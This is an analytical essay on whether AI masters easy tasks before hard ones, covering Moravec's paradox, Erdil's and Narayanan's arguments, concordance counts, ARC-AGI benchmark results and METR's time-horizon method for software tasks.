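# Whether AI progress runs from easy tasks to hard ones

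## What the claim says and how it could be tested

The bottom-up claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) masters easier tasks before harder ones. Many people read the history of computing this way. Computers took over arithmetic in the middle of the twentieth century, beat the world chess champion in 1997, learned to recognise objects in photographs in the 2010s, and have since begun to write prose and software.

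If AI progress ran from easy tasks to hard ones, anyone who could rank kinds of work by difficulty could also roughly predict which kind AI would change next. The claim conflicts with Moravec's paradox, the well-known observation that machines did well early on at things people find hard and badly at things people find easy. Neither can be right or wrong until someone defines difficulty and says how to measure it, and much of the disagreement is about how to do that.

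### The flooded landscape

The best-known picture of AI's advance comes from *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by Hans Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec described human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. "Advancing computer performance is like water slowly flooding the landscape," he wrote. By his account, the water had begun to cover the lowlands fifty years earlier, displacing human calculators and record clerks, and had now reached the foothills. At that rate, he expected it to cover the peaks within another fifty years.

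Reposts of the passage give different dates for it. The journal received the article in December 1997, a few months after IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and Carnegie Mellon's record lists its publication date as March 1998.

Judged by what people find easy, the flood in Moravec's text moves roughly from hard tasks to easy ones. Height in his landscape stands for how good people are at a task, and the water covers the low ground first. Walking is therefore high and arithmetic is low. He wrote that everybody lives on the mountaintops, while the lower ground takes great effort to reach and only a few people work each patch of it.

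The physicist Max Tegmark redrew the landscape for his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI: The Great Flood* (Thompson, 2023) reproduces the caption. In Tegmark's version, elevation represents how difficult a task is for computers. The water then has to rise from the bottom, because whatever machines manage first counts as low ground. The drawing can therefore illustrate either Moravec's paradox or a truism, depending on what height measures.

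### Three versions of the claim

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are programs that learn to predict what comes next in text and can then answer questions, write code or operate other software. The examples a model learns from, which include very large amounts of text, are its training data. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers.

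The claim that AI progresses from easy tasks to hard ones can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

In the ordering version, AI masters the easier of any two tasks first, whether or not the same machine does both. Moravec's article gives an example that fits. The checkers program Chinook consistently beat the human world champion from 1994 on, and Deep Blue won at chess, the harder game, three years later.

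The nesting version is the claim that a model able to do a hard task can, at that same moment, also do the easier ones. It can fail even when AI masters tasks in the right order. Deep Blue came after the checkers program Chinook, as expected, but as built it could play only chess. Language models attempt almost any task put into words, but they have gaps too. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that questions easy for people were also easier for the models, but that scaling the models up had not produced a range of easy questions they reliably got right. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), the models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, while over 80% of people found them. Newer models have since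 overtaken those in both studies, so the results show that nesting can fail but are weak evidence of how often it fails now.

On the adjacency version, AI gains abilities close to those it already has. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, criticised this way of thinking in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He wrote that forecasters tend to picture future AI as present AI with a gradually widening circle of neighbouring tasks. His example is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI systems could and could not do at the time. It omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that stood out by 2025. The example is stronger evidence against the forecasters than against adjacency itself, because with hindsight one can always call image generation a neighbour of image recognition. The adjacency version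 lacks a measure of distance between tasks that is fixed in advance.

Economists have proposed two such measures. In the theoretical model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automating a task generates data that helps machines take over connected tasks. Automation then spreads along the links between tasks, and it can move quickly through one cluster while people still do most of the work elsewhere. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) measured nearness by position in a workflow. They found that people are more likely to hand a step to AI when they also hand over the steps around it, which they explain by the effort of checking AI's work. A data scientist who asks AI for a report has to verify the report anyway, so letting AI also run the analysis behind it adds no second round of checking, only a somewhat higher risk of failure. As a result, people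 can end up giving AI a step that, taken alone, a person would do better. This is evidence about where people use AI, though, and AI can have an ability for years before anyone uses it.

None of this requires a scale of difficulty. AI could spread from one task to similar but harder tasks as readily as to similar but easier ones. It could also master tasks strictly in order of difficulty while jumping between unrelated fields.

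### What "easy" can mean

The ordering and nesting versions do need a scale, and at least four are in circulation.

The most natural meaning of "easy" is easy for people. This can be measured by how often people err, by how much time or training they need, or by asking them, but these measures do not always agree. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) compared several signals of difficulty on about 3,600 items from a language-understanding dataset. Sentence length, rare words and similar features predicted neither where human annotators disagreed about the answer nor which items were hard for the models to learn. The annotators' disagreement, however, did correlate with difficulty for the models. The three models were small and old (one was GPT-2), but this does not affect the finding that two reasonable indicators of human difficulty were unrelated. Asking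 people also introduces a bias. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that people call a task hard when the best performers are far better than ordinary ones, so anything that nearly everyone does well, such as controlling their muscles, seems easy however much machinery it takes.

Easy can also mean quick for a skilled person to do. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, uses this meaning. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives it some support. The paper estimated how difficult tasks were for models from which models solved which tasks, and found that difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human working time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount of difficulty.

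A task may instead be easy because there is plenty of training data for it. Erdil expects machines to take over tasks earlier where they can learn from far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. He names software engineering, which has huge amounts of public code, as one such task.

The remaining meaning of "easy" is needing little computing power. Moravec ranked abilities this way in the same article as his flood metaphor, using millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Tracking a white line takes about 1 MIPS, following a road 100, finding objects in clutter 10,000, and matching a whole human brain perhaps 100 million. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS machine. By this measure, championship chess ranks far above finding objects in clutter, which is one ingredient of hand-eye coordination, yet his landscape puts chess in the foothills and hand-eye coordination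 on a peak. Some of the discrepancy arises because the chess figure is what one brute-force machine used, not the minimum needed, but the two scales still give different orders.

Erdil compares two tasks that show how much the meanings of "hard" differ. Multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head is slow and hard for people, but a computer can multiply them with very little computation and no training data. Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph takes a person seconds, but machines needed large collections of example pictures and the graphics processors of the 2010s to do it.

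A fair test of the bottom-up claim needs a measure of difficulty that is fixed without looking at AI's results. *ChatGPT* (2023), an early evaluation of OpenAI's chatbot on 25 tasks, defined a task's difficulty as 100% minus the best recent model's score. That definition is sensible for comparing one chatbot with its rivals, but it turns the bottom-up claim into "AI has mastered first the tasks that it has mastered", which no evidence could contradict. The same problem can be harder to notice. For example, *BRIDGE* can be used to estimate human working times for new benchmarks from how well models do on them. Those estimates save the expense of timing people, but they can't be used to test whether models master short tasks first, because they are based on the models' successes. Similarly, if someone decides that a task was "well supplied" with data only after AI has mastered it, the data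 explanation will always fit.

### Counting pairs

Given such a scale, a simple measure for the ordering version is concordance, the share of task pairs in which AI mastered the easier task first. A list of *n* tasks contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A concordance of 1 means AI mastered the tasks strictly from easy to hard, 0.5 means there was no overall tendency either way, and 0 means it went strictly from hard to easy.

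Take five tasks and rank them by human ease.

| Task, easiest for people first | When machines mastered it |
|---|---|
| Boxing the cats in a photograph | about 2015 |
| Folding laundry in an unfamiliar home | still awaited in January 2026 |
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | 1950s |
| Chess, against the best players | 1997 |
| Go, against the best players | 2016 |

Five tasks make ten pairs. In five of them, AI managed the easier task first: cats before laundry, cats just barely before Go, multiplication before chess and Go, and chess before Go. In the other five, AI managed the harder task first: multiplication and chess before cats, and multiplication, chess and Go before laundry. Concordance is therefore 5/10, or 0.5.

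The ranking and the dates are illustrative. The laundry entry is based on *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, which treats clothes-folding home robots as still to come. Any date after 2016 gives the same count. The cat entry is less certain, because Erdil says only that machines matched people at the task in the 2010s. If that happened after Go, concordance drops to 0.4. The pass mark also varies by row, from an ordinary person's performance for cats to the world's best for chess.

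The choice of tasks matters more than any of these details. With only multiplication, chess and Go, concordance is 1. Removing Go from the original five tasks gives 2/6, or 0.33. Narayanan's case against Moravec's paradox centres on this choice. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. He argues that researchers find neither group interesting, so they remember the tasks where people and machines differ, which makes the paradox look like a law.

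His argument counts equally against the bottom-up claim. If we add the undeciphered scripts and the stock prices to the five tasks, classing both as hard for people and not yet done by machines, and leave out pairs in which machines have mastered neither task, 13 of 18 pairs are in order. Concordance is then 0.72, though no machine's abilities have changed. A concordance figure is meaningful only if the tasks were chosen by a rule, such as including every task in an occupation.

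The disorder in the example lies between domains. All four pairs within a domain are in order (the three symbolic tasks among themselves, and the cats before the laundry), but only one of the six pairs that match a seeing or handling task with a symbolic one is. One reader of the forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* argued that this is what to expect in general, because difficulty has many separate scales and human abilities cover only a narrow band of each. But *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compared children with models that handle both images and text, found the reverse. Across its six kinds of cognitive task, the ones that were harder for children tended to be harder for models, while the agreement among items within a kind was weak. Six kinds of task are too few to establish the opposite rule, so this result serves better as a counterexample.

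### From dates to success rates

Concordance counts a one-year lead the same as a sixty-year lead, and it requires a date for every task. Researchers more often have success rates, which they tend to convert to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance gives 0, a 90% chance about 2.2 and a 99% chance about 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine in ten failures, and the scale reflects this by making it a much larger step than going from 50% to 59%.

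The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the log-odds of a right answer to θ − β. The chance of a right answer is therefore 50% when ability equals difficulty. The order of difficulty is the same for every test-taker, and as ability rises, the chance of a right answer passes 50% on the easiest questions first. This is the bottom-up claim in mathematical form, provided the difficulties that fit people also fit machines.

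*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checked that proviso on medical licensing questions, English reading tests and the SAT college admission test, all with difficulty measured from real students' results. More than 20 language models rated how hard the questions were, and their ratings correlated with the student difficulties at only 0.28 on average, where 1 would be the same order and 0 no relation. The β values fitted to the models' own right and wrong answers agreed with the student difficulties even less. The models easily answered many questions that students struggled with. That counts against a shared order, but it also leaves few failures from which to rank the questions, which lowers the correlation whatever the true order is.

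## Ordering tasks by how hard people find them

Exam questions cover only a small part of what people can do. The best-known claim about the whole range, from walking to proving theorems, is that AI tends to master the tasks people find hard before the ones they find easy.

### Moravec's observation

The claim goes back to *Mind Children* (1988), where Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers and intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

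*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the history behind the remark. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, as long as someone typed in the moves. A machine that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

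Moravec put rough numbers on the contrast, judging the average computer of 1991 to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. For arithmetic, he could point to a computer's calculation of pi to more than a billion decimal places in 1989. The longest calculation by hand, by William Shanks in 1873, took several years to reach 707 digits and was wrong after the 527th. For perception, he relied on an estimate that matching the human retina would take a billion computations per second, which he scaled up to ten trillion for the whole brain. These figures are evidence about the order in which machines master tasks only if computing power is the main obstacle.

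His explanation was evolutionary. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain evolved to do both efficiently. People failed to notice how remarkable these skills are because every human and most animals share them. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it, but until computers arrived they had nothing better to compare themselves with.

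Moravec's account gives a reason why skills that feel effortless should be hard to build into a machine. This supports only half of the popular version of the paradox, which also holds that everything that feels hard should be easy to build. Forecasting wars, for example, is difficult for people and has no long evolutionary history, yet nothing in the account implies that a computer would do it well.

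### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil thinks Moravec was partly right. He points out that basic communication is also an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do, so a skill's age can't be the only thing that matters. His own version of the argument, published in December 2024, starts from the amount of information in the human genome.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If the strength of each takes one byte to record, the brain holds about 100 terabytes. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes (two bits per base pair would give 750, but the argument would be the same). The connections hold over 100,000 times as much information as the genome, so the genome can't be a list of their strengths. It has room for the brain's general layout, the rules by which it learns, and some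 instincts. A genome that small can still pass on a good deal of skill through compact rules. A foal, for example, can walk within hours of birth. Erdil concludes that evolution resembles designing a neural network and its training method, while the training itself happens during each person's life.

He then estimates how much computation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Each synapse fires 1 to 100 times a second, and he counts each firing as roughly one operation. By this count, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about as many as one H100, a graphics processor used for AI. A person has lived roughly a billion seconds by age 30, which gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP for a lifetime of learning.

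Erdil estimates that the leading AI systems of 2024 matched or exceeded the brain in computing power and learned from far more data. He treats performance as the product of computing power, data and algorithms. If AI's algorithms were as good as the brain's, AI would already be superhuman, so the brain's must be better. But they aren't better for every task. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

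Erdil argues that the brain's best algorithms should be for skills that are old and in which being better mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is extremely valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Communication is old, but for most of its history speaking well brought little advantage because listeners were bad at communicating too. The reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too recent. Erdil therefore expects AI to take over a task earlier if evolution has done little to optimise the brain for it, and also if training data is plentiful. This would explain why fluent chatbots came before autonomous robots.

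The weak point in Erdil's argument is that it attributes to algorithms whatever computing power and data leave unexplained. This is reasonable for language, since a model reads far more text than any person could, but it is less secure for movement. A child gets years of continuous feedback from its own muscles and skin, and it is far from clear that any robot has learned from as much. If robots lack data, their clumsiness doesn't show that evolution found better algorithms. The argument also assumes that evolution kept finding improvements over evolutionary time. Erdil's evidence for this is that current AI does poorly at some tasks, which is what he is trying to explain, and he grants that it isn't decisive.

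### The gap between ordinary and best performers

Nobody can look up how much selection pressure a task such as bookkeeping has faced, so Erdil uses how much people differ in skill as a proxy. Where selection was strong, people differ little because almost everyone inherited a good version of the skill. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's for genetic reasons, but he thinks one person could easily be ten times as productive as another in mathematical research. He expects AI to take over a task earlier when the gap between the median person and the best performers is wider.

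The comparison has to be between people with the same amount of training. A chess master may have practised for thousands of hours longer than someone who learned the rules as a child, so the gap in skill between them reflects practice as much as evolution. Few occupations allow a comparison between equally practised people, so anyone using the proxy usually has to guess.

Even with practice held equal, the proxy can mislead. Almost any adult can learn never to lose at tic-tac-toe, so the gap between the median and the best player is close to zero. According to the proxy, the game should have been among the last tasks AI mastered, but it was one of the first. The gap is also zero for reading an undeciphered script, because no one can do it. In both cases, people perform alike for reasons unrelated to selection.

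Skilled movement is a harder case for the proxy. The best footballers, violinists and surgeons are far better than ordinary people, very likely even after equal training, so by the proxy their work should be automated early. Erdil expects surgery to hold out because it requires dexterity, which follows the theory rather than the proxy. One could reply that the best surgeons differ from the rest in judgement, while everyone shares the basic control of the hands. But then the answer depends on which part of the job is measured.

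The size of the gap between people also depends on the units used to measure it. A champion sprinter may run only about twice as fast as an ordinary person but would win every race between them. Erdil offers the proxy as one signal among many and says that it doesn't always work well.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied the idea to the whole US labour market. Schaal had three language models score about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. The models gave each task a score from 0 to 2 on each of four factors: the variation in people's performance, the supply of training data, the need for knowledge that is hard to put into words, and the size of the brain's algorithmic advantage. On the equally weighted average of these scores, management, science and engineering were the most exposed kinds of work,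 and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least.

That is roughly the order Erdil predicted, but the agreement is weak evidence for his theory. The models' instructions described the theory's criteria and gave examples of high and low scores, including debugging software as a task with abundant data. Schaal acknowledges that these examples may have influenced the result, and he did not have people check the scores. The index is more useful for showing what the theory implies for each job.

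Schaal's results also suggest that performance variation and training data identify different jobs. He compared his scores with an earlier index of how far GPT-4 could cut the time that tasks take, holding eight other measures constant. A one-point rise in that index was associated with a rise of 0.74 in the data score but only 0.18 in the variation score. The earlier index measures what language models of that period might speed up, so a supporter of the proxy could argue that performance variation will better predict what later models can speed up.

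### Which tasks get counted

Narayanan objects, in an essay in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a sample of tasks, with a measure of how hard each is for people and for machines. The examples people cite are a poor sample, because researchers concentrate on two kinds of task. Some are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football. Researchers work on these because human players prove that the skill is possible. Others are laborious for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web. Industry invests in these because even small improvements are valuable. This leaves out the tasks from the previous section that are easy for both or hard for both.

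The five-task example from the previous section shows how much this matters. Its tasks were drawing boxes around cats in photographs, folding laundry, multiplying ten-digit numbers, chess and Go. Of the 10 pairs of tasks, 5 were in order. We can now add a task from each neglected group.

Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines. If it counts as the easiest task for people, and machines managed it in the 1950s but slightly later than multiplication, it is in order with every task except multiplication. Reading an undeciphered script is hard for both. It is the hardest task for people and no machine has done it, so it is in order with all five tasks that machines have mastered. It can't be compared with laundry, because machines have mastered neither. That leaves 20 pairs that can be compared, and 14 of them are in order.

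| Tasks counted | Pairs in order | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 5 of 10 | 0.50 |
| With tic-tac-toe | 9 of 15 | 0.60 |
| With tic-tac-toe and one undeciphered script | 14 of 20 | 0.70 |
| The original five with ten undeciphered scripts | 45 of 50 | 0.90 |
| The original five with ten more chores like laundry | 15 of 50 | 0.30 |

The last two rows show extreme choices of tasks. With ten scripts, AI's progress looks almost perfectly ordered from easy to hard, and with ten household chores it looks largely reversed. The result also depends on the human ranking. If tic-tac-toe counts as harder for people than boxing cats and folding laundry, the seven-task figure falls from 14 to 12 of 20.

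Narayanan's argument seriously weakens the general rule that tasks people find hard are easy for machines, and vice versa. It weakens the evolutionary version less, because that version covers only old skills under strong selection, not everything people find easy. Tic-tac-toe is easy for people but is not an old skill, so it is not an exception to Erdil's theory. Judging how bright an image is, another of Narayanan's examples, is closer to a real exception, though it is only a tiny part of seeing.

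Narayanan also criticises the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's idea of machine reasoning came from programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that could work out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well where the rules are completely specified, as in chess, and fail elsewhere. Reasoning about open-ended problems requires common sense, which believers in the paradox count as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on abilities that evolved much earlier and can't be learned apart from them, though he calls this speculation. He adds that the limits on machine reasoning may have nothing to do with biology. An AI can't test millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good, as it can with chess moves.

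Moravec and Narayanan disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Moravec had already listed common sense among the things computers were a million times worse at, and he complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. They differ over whether reasoning without common sense counts as reasoning. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open problems is more useful for predicting which work AI will change, because very few jobs have fixed rules like those of chess.

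### Opposed, unrelated or partly aligned

A more modest conclusion is that how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for AI. Single-digit sums are easy for both, geopolitical forecasting is hard for both, and other tasks are easy for one and hard for the other. If so, knowing how hard people find a task barely helps predict when AI will master it, and a fair sample of tasks would have a concordance near 0.5.

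Erdil rejects this view as well. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so the same things should tend to be hard for both. In his view, this agreement is hidden because natural selection works slowly and favored some abilities over others, which gave the brain a head start on some tasks. If so, how hard people find tasks should predict AI's progress fairly well among tasks with similar evolutionary histories, and badly between tasks with different ones. The comparison of models with children in the previous section found nearly the opposite, though it covered only six kinds of task.

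Some support comes from *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well models work out what other people believe, want and feel. It compared the models' accuracy on each type of task with how often two human experts gave the same answer. The two figures were close for most types, but on one group of tasks the experts agreed more than 90% of the time while the models' average accuracy was between 30% and 80%. *CogToM* treats this as a case of Moravec's paradox. But the whole benchmark tests a skill that evolved long ago, so evolution doesn't explain why the models did well on most of it and badly on this group. The group includes types of task that the benchmark introduced, so unfamiliarity is at least as good an explanation. Expert agreement is also an imperfect measure of ease, because it falls when a question is ambiguous as well as when it is hard.

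*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested AI agents on 108 long desktop computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across several programs. It graded difficulty for people by the time a skilled user would need, and a job counted as hard for the agents if five models averaged less than 0.3 out of 1 on it. Of the jobs that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for the agents, compared with 57.4% of medium-length jobs and 44.4% of those under half an hour. Jobs that were harder for people therefore tended to be harder for the agents, but only loosely, since just 11.1% of the jobs that were easy for people were also easy for the agents.

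Many of the exceptions involved watching the screen. A person closes a moving pop-up window without thinking, whereas an agent that works from occasional screenshots clicks where the window used to be. This resembles Moravec's paradox, though part of the cause is how the agent receives its information, which engineers can change. The sample may also include as few as nine easy jobs, since the shares for them are all ninths. The designers deliberately included known weaknesses of such agents, which makes short jobs look harder for AI than they usually are.

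### Puzzles built to be easy for people

AI researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles show how long a gap between people and machines can last once developers work on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly contest built around the puzzles, says an important characteristic of the tasks is that they are easy for people and hard for AI. The puzzles provide a record of scores over time, but they can't show that easy tasks in general are hard for machines, because the designers aim for that gap.

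In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees examples of an input turned into an output, works out the rule, and applies it to a new input. Two people who tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. Some untrained people can therefore do each task, but we can't infer an average person's score from this, since a task that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify.

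The 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 ran from March to November and attracted 1,455 teams. Contest entries are programs built for these puzzles, and they run under tight limits on computing power. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the winning score as 24.03% and reports, secondhand, that the following year's winner scored 91.25%. General-purpose models, which run without those limits, had reached similar scores by July 2026. That month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported 90.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, sixteen months after the first ARC-AGI-2 contest opened.

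The third version was meant to restore the gap. Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to explore and work out the goal. People solved all 135 games without preparation. AI systems are scored differently, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The score on each level is the number of actions needed by the second best of ten first-time human players, divided by the number the AI needed, then squared, with a maximum of 1.

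Scores are measured against the second-best of ten players. Someone who finishes every level but takes 50% more actions than that player would score only 44%. The newsletter writer Alberto says in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%, but this is hard to reconcile with that baseline. An AI score of 60% could already match a typical person.

The software around the model, called a harness, also has a large effect on scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material instead of losing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as accepting such general settings if they are open to all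 users and were not made for the benchmark.

By September 2026, ARC-AGI-3 had two official harnesses, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. The September scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

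| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-3 score | Test conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch | 0.37% | Official harness | The Decoder |
| By July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official harness | Alberto |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official harness | Alberto |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official harness | Alberto |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official harness | The Decoder |
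| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own run, earlier reasoning kept | The Decoder |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness | ARC Prize |
| December | Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% | Contest rules | Faisal |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter harness | Faisal |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol may not be strictly comparable even apart from the harness. OpenAI's title refers to tripled scores, but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is almost fivefold, so the company probably used a different baseline. Results on the public demonstration games are even weaker evidence, because developers can study those games beforehand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a self-reported 100% on them from July. In an earlier test reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handwritten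 harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

In ARC Prize's own tests, the best score rose in less than six months from under 1% to 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness. This is consistent with Erdil's theory. The games have no time pressure and need no dexterity, so they rely little on the skills that evolution has refined most, and a gap there should close once developers put data and effort into it. But the results fit Narayanan's view equally well. He thinks such gaps mostly reflect what researchers have not yet worked out how to do, and he notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until the advances of 2012 and 2013. The two views differ over robots, which on-screen puzzles can't test. Erdil expects work that depends on dexterity to resist automation for longer, whereas Narayanan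 thinks a breakthrough could come at any time.

It is also unclear how much of the gain carries over to other puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though The Decoder found no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of game, although his test can't identify the data Anthropic used. If he is right, the gap has closed faster on one family of puzzles than on unfamiliar ones.

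## Ordering tasks by length: software and other measured domains

The time people take to complete a task is the best measure of human difficulty for testing the bottom-up claim, because researchers can record it before any model has tried the task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has used this measure since March 2025 to track the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

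Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person 3 seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longest is an eight-hour job to make a program for testing stock trades against past data run about thirty times faster.

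METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them doing the tasks. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If a task has no usable times, researchers estimate its length. Each AI agent (a language model plus software that lets it run commands and use tools) then attempts every task about eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

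METR then fits a logistic success-duration curve to each model's results. With logarithms to base 2, its formula is:

log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The formula is close to the Rasch model from the first section, except that the difficulties come from timing people rather than from the test-takers' answers.

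The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate. An 80% chance has log-odds of about 1.39, so the 80% horizon lies 1.39/*b* halvings below the 50% horizon. On METR's tasks, *b* averages roughly 0.6, which makes the 80% horizon about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter.

If a model has a two-hour horizon, a job that would take a person eight hours is two doublings beyond it, so the log-odds of success are −1.2 and the model succeeds about 23% of the time. If horizons double every four months, the best model will have an eight-hour horizon after 8 months and will succeed at the job half the time. After 16 months, the horizon will be 32 hours and the chance of success 77%. By the same formula, the chance of success reaches 99% about two and a half years after it reaches 50%. That last figure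 is only an extrapolation. METR (2026) says in a January note on the measure's limits that fitting a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths.

The formula also implies roughly how often a model that completes only one of two software tasks completes the shorter one. When one task is four times as long as the other, the odds are 3.3 to 1, or about 77%, whatever the model's horizon. The figure is 65% for tasks that differ twofold in length and 88% for tasks that differ tenfold. These estimates assume that, once the lengths are known, success on one task doesn't help predict success on the other, and that doubling a task's length has the same effect everywhere on the scale.

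The second assumption fails over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing the slope between difficulty and the logarithm of task length to vary. Difficulty rose steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Length therefore does little to predict whether a model will manage a 3-minute task before a 20-minute one. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

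### Why longer tasks are harder

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, a long task is a chain of steps, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, and one failure ruins the whole task. Success would then decay exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon would be its half-life, and doubling a task's length would square the chance of success.

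The two curves agree at the horizon and separate on either side of it. For the model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, they predict:

| Time the task takes a person | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

Under a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. METR had measured a ratio of a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord thought was close enough given the noise. He judged that his curve fitted about as well as METR's with one fewer parameter. If he was right, an eight-hour job need not contain anything harder than a one-hour job. Agents would fail at it more often because it has more places to go wrong and they rarely recover from a mistake.

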